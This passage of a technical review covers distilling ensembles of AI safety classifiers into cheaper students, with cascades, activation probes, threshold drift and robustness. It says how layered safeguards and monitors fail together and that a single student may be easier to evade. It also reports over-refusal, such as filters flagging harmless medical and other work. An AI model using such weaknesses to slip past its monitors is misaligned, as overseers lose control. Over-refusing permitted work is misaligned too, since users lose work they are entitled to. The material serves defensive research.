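A student that returns only scores can't compare reasons. If the teachers write explanations, developers could record the state of each training input and train the student to predict it with an extra output. No one appears to have published a study of this approach.

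### Disagreement between two versions of a message

Disagreement can also come from running one classifier on two versions of a message. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) fine-tuned a multilingual BERT model on English posts labelled as hateful or not. They tested it on 3,017 English posts and on mixed Tamil-English versions of the same posts. The system allowed posts that scored below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80 and sent the rest for review. The researchers chose these thresholds using separate English posts and didn't adjust them for the mixed-language text.

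The system's action changed for about 27% of the posts. The researchers compared two remedies. One sends a post for review if the classifier's confidence is below 0.965, and the other does so if the English and mixed versions lead to different actions.

| Text and rule | Hateful posts allowed | Harmless posts flagged | Posts sent for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, original thresholds | 4.0% | 6.9% | 13.8% |
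| Mixed, original thresholds | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Mixed, confidence rule | 1.6% | 3.2% | 41.7% |
| Mixed, disagreement rule | 0.3% | 4.6% | 35.5% |

The disagreement rule missed fewer hateful posts than the confidence rule and needed fewer reviews, but it flagged more harmless posts. We can compare the rules using the penalties above, which are 4 for a miss, 1 for a wrong removal and 0.3 for a review. If flagging a post means removing it, the disagreement rule has the lowest penalty for mixed text, whatever share of the test posts is hateful. Its penalty is 0.12 to 0.15 per post, compared with 0.16 to 0.19 for the confidence rule and 0.13 to 0.19 for the original thresholds.

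This is an example of the shift described above, in which a classifier's confidence becomes less reliable on unfamiliar text. But the disagreement rule also had the unusual advantage of access to the original English post. In practice, an operator would receive only the mixed version and have to translate it, which takes time and can introduce errors. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues didn't measure the added time or errors.

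On posts entirely in Tamil, the disagreement rule sent 67.5% for review and the confidence rule 78.6%. With so many escalations, neither rule is a practical substitute for training the classifier on Tamil.

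## Speed, cost and accuracy

A distilled student can return verdicts sooner than its ensemble, use less hardware, or both. The loss in accuracy is harder to measure because the result depends on the labels and threshold that developers choose for the comparison. The two main alternatives to the student are a cascade that rarely runs its compute-heavy classifier and a small guard model trained without an ensemble.

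### Latency and computation

Latency is the time it takes to get a score for a message, while computation is the total work the hardware does. Suppose five teachers take 40, 45, 50, 60 and 120 milliseconds to score a message. They take 315 milliseconds if they run one after another. If they run in parallel on five graphics cards, they take 120 milliseconds, the time of the slowest, but use 315 milliseconds of graphics-card time. Compared with the parallel setup, a student that takes 15 milliseconds on one card cuts latency by a factor of 8 and graphics-card time by a factor of 21.

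Waiting for the slowest teacher also makes delays more common. If each of five teachers independently takes more than 200 milliseconds on 1% of messages, an ensemble that needs all five scores takes that long on almost 5%.

Computation depends mainly on a model's size and the amount of text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a standard approximation of two operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Five teachers with 8 billion parameters each therefore need about 80 billion operations per token. A student with 400 million parameters needs 0.8 billion, which is 1% as many.

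Latency usually falls less than computation. The HarmAug student needed under 1% of its teacher's computation but 25% of its time. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues explain that in very small models, memory access and software overhead take longer than the arithmetic. A student can also save time without being smaller. In the earlier experiment, one run of a model replaced many and was 11 to 36 times faster.

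Processing messages in batches lowers the cost of each message but makes it wait longer. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports timings for a guard with 8 billion parameters on one graphics card. The guard took 70 milliseconds per message when messages arrived one at a time. In batches of 50, it used 25 milliseconds of hardware time per message, but each batch took about 1.2 seconds. A chatbot that must screen a prompt before answering needs a quick result, while a platform that checks old posts overnight can use large batches.

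Distillation requires extra computation, but a busy service recovers it quickly. Labelling 100,000 texts takes as much computation as running the ensemble on 100,000 messages of the same length, which a service with a million messages a day handles in less than two and a half hours. Training adds little if the student is small, because one training pass over the texts takes only about three times as much computation as scoring them with the student.

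### Guards that write out their reasoning

A guard that returns only a score needs one forward pass, or one run of the whole network, per message. Writing out its reasoning first adds another pass for each token written. Two systems from 2026 keep some of the benefit of reasoning without writing it out, by training a student to represent the teacher's reasoning in its activations.

Islam and colleagues' student model, LR-Guard, learns from a teacher that writes the strongest case that a prompt is safe, then the strongest case that it is unsafe, and compares the two. LR-Guard instead adds 32 trainable placeholder tokens to the prompt, 8 for each case and 16 for the comparison, and processes everything in one pass. Training makes its activations at each group of placeholders resemble the teacher's activations for that stage. Training also uses the teacher's verdict probabilities and human labels.

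The saving depends on how much the guard writes. The table gives the time per message in milliseconds:

| Output | Batch size | Teacher | LR-Guard | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 1 | 9,360 | 70 | 133 times |
| Verdict only | 50 | 558 | 25 | 23 times |
| Verdict and list of unsafe phrases | 1 | 9,821 | 505 | 19 times |
| Verdict and list of unsafe phrases | 50 | 664 | 61 | 11 times |

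LR-Guard takes 505 milliseconds to process a single message and spends most of that time listing the unsafe phrases, so an operator who needs only a score can save most of it by skipping the list. LR-Guard can also reconstruct the written reasoning when a reviewer wants it, which raises the total to 2,800 milliseconds. One annotator reviewed a sample of 100 prompts and judged that the reconstruction preserved all three parts of the teacher's reasoning in 72 of them.

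LR-Guard was about as accurate as its teacher. Trained and tested on each of three datasets in turn, it had F1 scores of 88.0, 88.9 and 83.7, compared with 87.2, 89.1 and 82.3 for the teacher.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, built a guard with 4 billion parameters for policies that operators write themselves. It uses ten latent tokens, which are internal states that stand in for written reasoning. Each depends on the one before, so each needs an extra pass. On a test with reordered and altered policies, the researchers compared several amounts of reasoning:

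| Version | Accuracy | Time per message |
|---|---|---|
| No latent tokens | 68.1% | not reported |
| Ten latent tokens | 72.2% | 871 ms |
| A larger number of latent tokens | 73.5% | 1,344 ms |
| Written reasoning | 73.1% | about 4,200 ms |

Ten latent tokens thus recovered about four fifths of the gain from written reasoning in about a fifth of the time.

Over two benchmarks, LPG averaged 84.5% accuracy at 748 milliseconds, while a general model of the same size that writes out its reasoning averaged 71.1% at 8,383 milliseconds. Much of LPG's lead came from one benchmark that closely matched its training data. On the harder benchmark, DynaGuard, an 8-billion-parameter guard model, scored 71.8%, almost as high as LPG, and took 1,091 milliseconds.

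Each of these students learned from one teacher, but an ensemble could also include teachers that write out their reasoning, since they would do so only once, when labeling the training texts. At 558 milliseconds per text, LR-Guard's teacher would need about 15.5 hours to label 100,000 texts on one graphics card, and five such teachers would need about 78 hours in total.

### Classifiers for ordinary processors

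In August 2026, da Cruz Filho and colleagues published a recipe for safety classifiers that run on CPUs. They chose the teacher by testing candidate guards on independently labelled prompts. Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters had the highest macro-F1, at 0.517 (the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all seven categories), and the lowest false-positive rate on harmless prompts, at 6.8%. The version with 1 billion parameters largely failed to label self-harm and sensitive information. The researchers left out guards above 8 billion parameters because their graphics card couldn't run them efficiently.

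The students ranged from a classifier that uses word and character frequencies to a small language model. The baseline for comparison is the teacher's macro-F1 of 0.556 and false-positive rate of 4.8% in the final evaluation. Macro-F1 was measured on 1,176 harmful prompts and the false-positive rate on 600 harmless ones. The time is the median for one request on a six-core desktop processor.

| Model | Parameters | Macro-F1 | False-positive rate | Time |
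|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, the teacher | 8 billion | 0.556 | 4.8% | not measured |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.503 | 3.8% | 128 ms |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 0.500 | 10.3% | 24 ms |
| MiniLM | 22 million | 0.499 | 20.7% | 8 ms |
| TextCNN | about 4 million | 0.451 | 20.8% | 0.4 ms |
| Word and character frequencies | not applicable | 0.529 | 25.2% | 1.1 ms |

DistilBERT is fast enough for a large service. It takes 24 milliseconds per prompt, so one processor could screen about 3.5 million prompts a day if they arrived evenly. On two virtual processor cores, as in a small rented server, the time rose only to 28 milliseconds. The researchers didn't time the teacher on the same processor, so the exact speed-up can't be calculated from the study.

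The reported accuracy and speed figures for the Qwen student come from different versions of the model. The researchers timed a compressed version that stores each weight in 8 bits, and its macro-F1 was only 0.467. Developers should measure accuracy on the version they plan to run.

The frequency-based classifier had the highest macro-F1 of the students but flagged a quarter of the harmless prompts. The macro-F1 test contains only harmful prompts, so the score drops when a classifier names the wrong category but not when it flags harmless prompts. Qwen's advantage over its teacher in false positives is uncertain because it amounts to 6 prompts out of 600 and the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

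All the models had trouble with harmful advice and nonviolent crime, where neither the teacher nor any of the three strongest students had an F1 score above 0.42. A larger student would not solve this problem, which Da Cruz Filho and colleagues blame on the definition of harmful advice, because it overlaps with both harmless advice and the crimes being discussed.

### Why agreement with the teacher is the wrong yardstick

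When a student model is tested against its teacher's labels, it scores higher for copying the teacher's mistakes. In the evaluation described earlier, the teacher missed 26.4% of harmful prompts, and a perfect copy would have missed the same ones.

A student's agreement with its teacher sets only loose limits on the student's accuracy. If a teacher is right on 90% of messages and a student gives the same verdict on 95%, the student's accuracy can be anywhere from 85% to 95%. It is 95% if the teacher was wrong on every message where they differ, and 85% if the teacher was right on all of them. Measuring the student's actual accuracy requires independent labels.

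Some training methods deliberately reduce agreement between student and teacher. When LR-Guard's teacher contradicts the human label, Islam and colleagues stop training the student on the teacher's verdict and on its comparison of the two cases. They keep a quarter of the usual weight on the two cases themselves, which may still be useful when the verdict is wrong. LR-Guard can therefore surpass its teacher, but being right where the teacher is wrong would lower its score on a test of agreement.

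Agreement between the student model and the ensemble is the right test of whether the student reproduces the ensemble's disagreement signals, or whether the ensemble's thresholds will work for the student. To measure accuracy, developers should score both against the same independent labels.

### Accuracy at a fixed false-positive rate

A classifier can catch more harmful messages by flagging more messages overall. In the block-or-pass test by da Cruz Filho and colleagues, DistilBERT caught 77.1% of harmful prompts and its teacher caught 73.6%, but DistilBERT also flagged more than twice as many harmless prompts. Every model used a threshold of 0.5, so the test doesn't show which of the two would catch more at the same false-positive rate.

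An F1 score can hide large differences of this kind. Islam and colleagues trained three versions of LR-Guard on different datasets and tested all of them on Aegis 2.0:

| Training data | F1 | False-positive rate | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.3 | 16.5% | 9.7% |
| WildGuardMix | 82.4 | 40.1% | 6.0% |
| ToxicChat | 79.0 | 12.4% | 27.8% |

The second and third versions differ by only 3.4 points in F1, but one flags 40% of harmless prompts, more than three times as many as the other. Most services could not use a guard that flags so many.

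As the first section showed, false positives matter more when harmful messages are rare. If a share π of traffic is harmful, then

precision = recall · π / (recall · π + FPR · (1 − π))

where FPR is the false-positive rate. *StepShield* (2026) applies this formula to systems that watch AI agents for misbehaviour. A language model used as a judge had a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%. In the test data, 8.1% of cases were harmful, so 60% of its alerts were correct. With the same detector, this would fall to 15% if harmful cases made up 1% of traffic, and to 1.7% if they made up 0.1%.

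Developers should choose an acceptable false-positive rate first and then compare how many harmful messages each classifier catches. For a rate of 1%, they score a sample of harmless messages with each classifier and set its threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed. The ensemble and the student will usually need different thresholds. For example, *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that its guard for specialised fields caught 86.2% of harmful prompts in its own test set at a false-positive rate of 1%.

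The sample used to set thresholds must resemble real traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that read a chatbot's internal signals. They used 200 prompts from a curated collection to set thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts. On prompts from real users, one detector flagged 12% to 27% of harmless ones, depending on the chatbot. Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts controlled false positives better, but detectors with a high AUROC could still miss most harmful prompts of some kinds. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend measuring detection separately for each kind of harmful prompt.

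The sample also needs to be large. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a classifier would flag about 10 of 10,000 harmless messages, and chance would often change that number by 30% or more. With 100,000 messages, the expected number is 100, and the typical variation is 10%.

### The cost of a cascade

The main alternative to replacing the ensemble is to keep it and run it less often. In a cascade, a cheap classifier checks every message and escalates some of them to an expensive one. The average cost per message is

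C = c₁ + e · c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the first and second stages, and e is the share of messages that the first stage escalates. If c₁ and c₂ are times instead, the same formula gives the average latency, although an escalated message waits for both stages.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes an early cascade in which the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. With c₂ set to 1, the formula gives

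C = 1/3 + 0.10 · 1 ≈ 0.43

The cascade should therefore use 43% as much compute as running the second classifier on everything. The first stage should account for 77% of that (0.33 / 0.43), the same share the paper reports. The second stage accounts for only the other 23%, so cutting the cascade's compute much further required a first stage that used less.

A distilled student can be that first stage. The table applies the formula to the five teachers and the student from the earlier example, assuming that the student escalates 5% of messages:

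| Design | Computation | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Five teachers on every message | 100% | slowest teacher |
| One teacher on every message | 20% | one teacher |
| Student, then five teachers on 5% | 6% | student |
| Student, then one teacher on 5% | 2% | student |
| Student alone | 1% | student |

Escalating 5% of messages to the full ensemble takes six times as much computation as running the student alone, but 94% less than running the ensemble on every message. The operator also has to keep all five teachers in memory, which may cost more than running them. In this design, the student's disagreement score only has to help choose which messages to escalate, because the teachers' outputs show how much they disagree on those messages.

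A cascade can't catch harmful messages that its first stage lets through. If the first stage escalates 98% of harmful messages and the second flags 90% of those, the cascade catches about 88%. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold. Its false positives use some extra computation but don't block anyone, because the second stage makes the final decision.

### A probe as the first stage

In January 2026, Anthropic reduced the cost of the first stage almost to zero. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* starts with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the protected chatbot's activations. The chatbot has to calculate these activations anyway to write its response. The paper gives the example of a probe that reads 4,096 activations in each of 46 layers of Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters. It needs

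2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many as the probe. The probe also adds almost no delay, since it scores each token as the chatbot writes it. It averages its scores over recent tokens so that a single unusual token doesn't trigger a flag.

If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final decision uses a weighted average of the two logits:

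z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

For a month from December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in a shadow deployment, which records what a system would block without blocking anything. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. In a million exchanges, that is 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. The table compares it with Anthropic's earlier systems:

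| System | Computation | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The cost formula also explains the last row. If the earlier cascade's 27.8% is 0.433 times the cost of its second stage, that stage costs about 64% on this scale. Running a classifier of the same cost on 5.5% of traffic gives the reported 3.5%, with the probe adding almost nothing.

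The new system had a slightly higher refusal rate than the previous cascade, but it protected a different chatbot at a different time, so the traffic may also have differed. These rates include correct refusals, so they are not false-positive rates. They do limit how common wrongful refusals could be, since harmless exchanges that the new system would have refused made up at most 0.05% of traffic.

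The probe and the classifier work well together because their errors are more independent than those of two text classifiers, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. The probe uses the chatbot's internal representation of an exchange instead of the text. Adding the probe to the classifier improved detection much more than adding a second, smaller text classifier did, and the probe takes far less compute to run.

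Like an ensemble's average, the weighted average hides disagreement between the two scores. An operator already has both scores for every escalated exchange, so recording the difference would require no extra classifier runs. The paper doesn't report whether the difference identifies exchanges that need review.

A developer could also distill the ensemble into a probe that reads the chatbot's activations. With five linear heads, one per teacher, the probe would need about 1.9 million operations per token in the Gemma example. But the activations may not contain everything the teachers use, and the developer can't retrain the chatbot just to improve a probe. A probe also needs access to the chatbot's internals, so it can't screen users' posts on a platform or protect a chatbot that the operator can reach only through another company's service.

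### Maintaining a probe

Updating the chatbot changes the activations that a probe takes as input. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying language model with a newer version without changing the probes or thresholds. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

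AUROC, which measures how well the probe ranks prompts, never changed by more than 0.0058 in these tests, so it would not have revealed the problem on its own. An update can raise the scores of harmful and harmless prompts together, which preserves their order but pushes many harmless prompts over the threshold.

The operator has to reset the threshold after every chatbot update, which is simple if they have kept a set of harmless prompts. Scoring these prompts with the new model and resetting the threshold brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, without new labels. A student that reads text doesn't depend on the chatbot's activations, but its threshold may still need checking if the new chatbot writes differently.

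### A small guard trained without an ensemble

Distilling an ensemble is only worthwhile if a model of the same size can't do as well when trained directly on labelled data. Shieldstral, a guard model with 3 billion parameters that Mistral released in August 2026, is a strong example of a model trained this way. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) report in *Shieldstral* that the model averages an F1 score of 84.9 on text benchmarks, the same as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which has 20 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning.

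Shieldstral takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, followed by the text. It computes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in one forward pass and converts them into a score. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, the model runs on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory.

The developers trained the guard on about 54.1 million examples. Most came from public datasets with different lists of harms, which they rewrote as yes-or-no questions. For another 4.4 million, a language model rewrote safe texts so that they violated one rule but not a similar one. Training on these examples taught the guard to tell related rules apart and raised its F1 score on unfamiliar categories from 61.1 to 84.4 in a validation test.

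On new policies, the finished guard scored 91.3, compared with 94.1 for GPT-OSS-Safeguard. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* reports that Artificial Analysis found the safety filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 sent 8% to 9% of tasks to a weaker model. It also reports that a medical physicist called the system unusable because his work often includes the word "nuclear". Because Shieldstral's policies are adjustable, an operator serving hospitals could phrase its question to avoid flagging medical uses of the word.

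Shieldstral's F1 scores use a fixed threshold of 0.5. Like other F1 comparisons, they don't show how many harmful messages the model would catch at a false-positive rate of 1% or 0.1%.

Its training also uses two ideas from ensembles. The developers used a language model to check the labels in the public datasets and removed examples where it disagreed with them. This reduces labelling errors, but it also removes many contested texts, which a student model needs in order to learn to predict when its teachers disagree. The developers then merged the weights of three versions of the model into one. Compared with the best single version on each test, merging raised F1 on the unfamiliar categories from 84.4 to 88.7 and lowered it on Aegis 2.0 from 88.5 to 88.0. The merged model takes no more compute to run than one version, but it returns a single score that doesn't show whether the three would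 have disagreed.

An operator could look for uncertainty by asking Shieldstral several questions about the same message, but the question comes before the text in the prompt, so the model has to process the whole text again for each one. Checking thirteen categories would take thirteen passes, or about 78 billion operations per token of the message, almost as many as the five 8-billion-parameter teachers use together. A student with separate heads scores every category for every teacher in one pass.

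## Whether the student inherits the ensemble's robustness

Adversarial robustness is how well a classifier performs on inputs chosen to make it fail. An ensemble can be more robust than its members because a wording that gets past one classifier may not get past the others. The student is a single model, so it could lose this protection even if it matches the ensemble's scores on ordinary traffic.

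No published study appears to have tested whether a student inherits the robustness of an ensemble of safety classifiers. In experiments on images, students sometimes inherited their teacher's robustness but often didn't, and very robust teachers sometimes produced weak students.

### How often classifiers fail together

Suppose a system blocks a message if either of two classifiers flags it. A harmful message gets through only if both miss it, which happens at the rate

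P = p₁ · p₂ + ρ · √(p₁ · (1 − p₁) · p₂ · (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates on the same harmful messages, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If each classifier misses 10%, the result depends heavily on ρ:

| Correlation between misses | Harmful messages that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

The effect grows with the number of classifiers. Five classifiers that each miss 10% of harmful messages independently would all miss the same message 0.001% of the time. If the difficulty of messages instead follows a Beta distribution, and the classifiers fail independently on messages of equal difficulty, a correlation of 0.5 between any two classifiers' misses means that all five miss 2.4% of harmful messages, more than 2,000 times as many.

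An ensemble that averages its scores gives weaker protection than one that blocks on any flag. If four of five teachers score a harmful message at 0.075 and the fifth scores it at 0.95, the average is 0.25 and the message passes at a threshold of 0.5. But the variance of the scores is 0.12, so an operator who escalates messages with high variance would still send it for review. The disagreement signal is therefore part of the ensemble's robustness, and the student needs to preserve it on deceptive messages as well as ordinary ones.

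### A study of seven safeguards

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measures how often different protections around a chatbot fail on the same harmful requests. The paper tests an 8-billion-parameter guard model, two probes that read the chatbot's activations, two filters for unusual text, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that compares the chatbot's answers across several altered copies of a prompt.

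The researchers took 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and generated test prompts separately for each safeguard. They counted each harmful answer from the chatbot as a failure and ran the whole test three times.

Two safeguards can fail on the same requests just because the chatbot answers some requests more readily than others. To measure this, the researchers also tested the chatbot without any safeguard. The results of two such runs correlated at 0.620 on average. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five pairs exceeded 0.620, by at most 0.026, far less than the measurement error.

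No pair of safeguards therefore failed together measurably more often than two runs of the same test with no safeguard. The safeguards' failures were still not independent, since most of these correlations were well above 0.5. Much of the overlap came from differences between the requests. When the researchers adjusted for how readily the unprotected chatbot answered each request, the average correlation for the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

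The low correlations for pairs that included the guard model (0.014 to 0.110) are weak evidence of diversity, because the guard failed on 3% of attempts and most other safeguards failed on more than 70%. With failure rates of 3% and 74%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.10, even if every attempt that gets past the guard also gets past the other safeguard.

These correlations also can't be used in the formula above, which requires both classifiers to receive the same inputs. In a separate test, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every safeguard on the same 800 prompts. Two of the seven almost never intervened and another two never did, so the results of the latter two were perfectly correlated with each other and with those of having no safeguard.

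The researchers then tested the safeguards together. Without the guard model, the other six failed on 57% of attempts, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone and 47% estimated for the combination from the separate tests. The full system, including the guard, failed on 2.3%, about the same as the guard alone. It also refused 83% of a set of harmless prompts, compared with 60% estimated from the separate results. Developers therefore need to measure an ensemble's robustness and false positives directly instead of calculating them from its members' results.

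The guard's failure rate rose from 3% to 19% in a test that generated prompts by a different method and used one thirtieth of the search effort, while the other safeguards' failure rates fell.

The study provides little evidence about ensembles of guard models, because only one of the seven safeguards was a separate guard. Another limitation is that the main chatbot was an open model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters. On a second chatbot, which refused more often, the correlation between runs without a safeguard varied too much for a useful comparison, from 0.17 to 0.50. Anthropic's probe and text classifier failed together less often than two text classifiers did. Two guards with different training data might likewise fail together less often than the safeguards in this study, but developers would have to measure this by running both guards on the same inputs.

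### Why matching scores isn't enough

Ordinary distillation trains the student to match the teachers' scores only on the transfer set. Suppose all five teachers detect a slang term for a drug, but no message in the transfer set contains it. A student that scores messages with the term at 0.9 has inherited the teachers' ability to detect it, but it can have the same training loss as a student that scores them at 0.1.

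To get past the student, a message also has to evade only one network, rather than every member of an ensemble that blocks on any flag. Separate heads help less than separate models, because a term that the shared body doesn't detect is likely to get past every head. Five heads that each miss 10% of harmful messages could together miss nearly 10%, while five teachers with a correlation of 0.5 would miss 2.4% in the example above.

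### Defensive distillation

*Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) recounts an early attempt to use distillation for robustness, in which a weak test gave a misleading result. In 2016, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, which trains a network on labels and then distils it at a chosen temperature into a second network of the same design. The second network did better on one kind of robustness test.

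In 2016 and 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used stronger tests to show that distillation had hidden the gradients the original test used to find errors, but had not removed the errors, so the improvement was not real robustness. Goldblum and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs used in many of the earlier experiments. Their teacher classified 94.8% of ordinary images correctly but none of those altered by a stronger test, and its distilled students also failed on all the altered images.

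Similarly, a student safety classifier that misses fewer test prompts than the ensemble may be more robust, or the prompts may exploit the ensemble's weaknesses more than the student's.

### Adversarially robust distillation

A robust teacher can sometimes produce a robust student. The usual way to make an image classifier robust is adversarial training, which repeatedly makes small changes to each image to increase the classifier's error, then trains the classifier to label the changed image correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly after such changes.

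Goldblum and colleagues first tried ordinary distillation on unaltered images. All the students in the table used MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones:

| Teacher | Images | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet18, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| WideResNet, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 5.5% |
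| WideResNet, a variant of adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 56.6% | 21.7% |
| WideResNet, adversarial training | CIFAR-100 | 28.4% | 1.3% |

The student distilled from the smaller robust teacher kept most of that teacher's robustness, although its training included no altered images. Students distilled from the larger teachers kept much less, even when the larger teacher was more robust than the smaller one. Developers therefore can't predict from a teacher's robustness how much of it ordinary distillation will preserve.

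On CIFAR-100, giving human labels a weight of 5% in the loss raised the student's accuracy on ordinary images from 25.5% to 75.9% but reduced its robust accuracy from 1.3% to 0.02%.

The researchers' alternative, adversarially robust distillation, trains the student to match the teacher's answer when its own input has changed. For a classifier with two classes, the loss can be written as

L = (1 − λ) · T² · KL(p_T(x) ‖ q_T(x + δ)) + λ · CE(y, q(x))

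The teacher's score p comes from the original input x, while the student's score q in the first term comes from the altered input x + δ. Within a set size limit, δ is the change that most increases the student's error. The temperature T and the weight λ on the label y work as they do in ordinary distillation, and the researchers usually set λ to 0.

With the ResNet18 teacher, this method raised the student's robust accuracy from 38.2% to 50.2%, above the teacher's 44.5%. A student can therefore become more robust than its teacher, but the extra robustness comes from training on altered inputs.

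For an ensemble, p becomes the combined score. The teachers score only original inputs, so a developer can reuse their stored scores. For text, a developer could replace the small change δ with several rewrites of each message that preserve its meaning, and train on the rewrite where the student does worst.

### Several robust teachers

Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022), in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, tested whether several robust teachers are better than one. Their teachers score the altered image x′ instead of the original, and the loss mixes the teachers' average with the true label:

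L = CE(a · p̄(x′) + (1 − a) · y, q(x′))

The weight a controls how much the student relies on the teachers. All the networks had the same design, and the four teachers differed only in their random starting weights. The table gives the student's robust accuracy on AutoAttack, a standard collection of tests:

| Images | No teacher | One robust teacher | Four robust teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.99% | 47.66% | 47.96% |
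| CIFAR-100 | 19.67% | 24.61% | 24.93% |

Going from one teacher to four added only about 0.3 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, this was about twice the typical variation between training runs.

The ensemble was hardly more robust than a single model. On a simpler test, its robust accuracy was 52.7%, compared with 53.6% for the single model. It scored higher on AutoAttack (51.6% vs. 47.0%), but Maroto and colleagues doubt that result because part of AutoAttack had stopped working properly on the ensemble. The student's small gain therefore probably came from better training targets rather than from any extra robustness in the ensemble.

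Averaging didn't reliably compensate for teachers without robust training. Replacing one such teacher with four reduced the student's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.6% to 43.4% but raised it on CIFAR-100 from 19.6% to 20.9%. The students were as large as their teachers, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a much smaller student replaces an ensemble.

Whether the teachers score original or altered inputs matters more if the student also predicts disagreement. Suppose all five teachers recognise a harmful message but split on a rewrite with the same meaning. If the student trains on the rewrite using the teachers' scores for the original, it learns to flag the rewrite and to report agreement. This could make its verdict more robust than the ensemble's, but it loses the ensemble's disagreement signal. If the student trains on the teachers' scores for the rewrite, it learns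 to report the disagreement but also learns a less certain verdict.

The second choice also takes more computation. In the earlier example, the student needed 1% as much computation as the ensemble, so running the student on ten rewrites of each of 100,000 messages takes as much as 10,000 ensemble runs. Having the teachers score the worst rewrite of each message adds 100,000 ensemble runs. If the developer repeats the selection on every pass through the data, the worst rewrites can change, and the teachers then have to score the new ones unless the developer has already stored their scores for all ten.

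### Confident teachers and weak students

A more robust teacher can produce a less robust student. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, distilled several publicly available image classifiers into the same small network. The table names four teachers after the first author of the work that introduced them:

| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Student's variance |
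|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson | 73.7% | 44.1% | 0.083 |
| Rebuffi | 64.2% | 50.9% | 0.027 |
| Gowal | 63.4% | 41.1% | 0.306 |
| Chen | 56.9% | 52.2% | 0.006 |

The variance in the last column measures how much the student's predictions on altered images depend on which training data it received. It is separate from the variance between teachers. The least robust of the four teachers produced the most robust student. The students distilled from the Bartoldson and Gowal teachers were less robust than a network of the same size trained adversarially without a teacher, which reached 46.5%.

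Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Gowal teacher was smaller than the Rebuffi teacher. The Bartoldson and Gowal teachers gave much more confident answers on images altered to deceive the student. Their students kept improving on the training images while losing robust accuracy on test images.

To test whether confidence was responsible, the researchers mixed increasing amounts of the true label into the Rebuffi teacher's answers. This made the answers more confident without changing the teacher, and the student's variance rose steadily. They then gave each training image a weight proportional to the entropy of the teacher's answer on the altered image, so that confident answers counted less. With the Bartoldson teacher, the student's robust accuracy reached 50.3%, compared with 44.9% for the best earlier method tested.

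Entropy weighting resembles the method of Wu and colleagues, which gives more weight to inputs on which teachers disagree. But their method keeps a weight of at least 1 on every unlabelled input, while the entropy weight is close to 0 wherever the teacher is confident. For a safety classifier, that would remove most of the influence of clearly harmful and clearly harmless messages on training, so a developer would need to check that the student still classifies them correctly.

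### Examples that a student can't learn robustly

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, traced the problem to particular training examples. For each of four network designs, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random seeds each. They then looked for training images that all 60 networks of a design misclassified after small changes to the image, even when each network was at its most robust point in training.

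Of the 50,000 images, 8,979 were what the researchers call robustly unlearnable for MobileNetV2, the smallest design, and 1,559 were for the largest. Whether an image is unlearnable depends on the network, because larger networks can learn many images that smaller ones can't.

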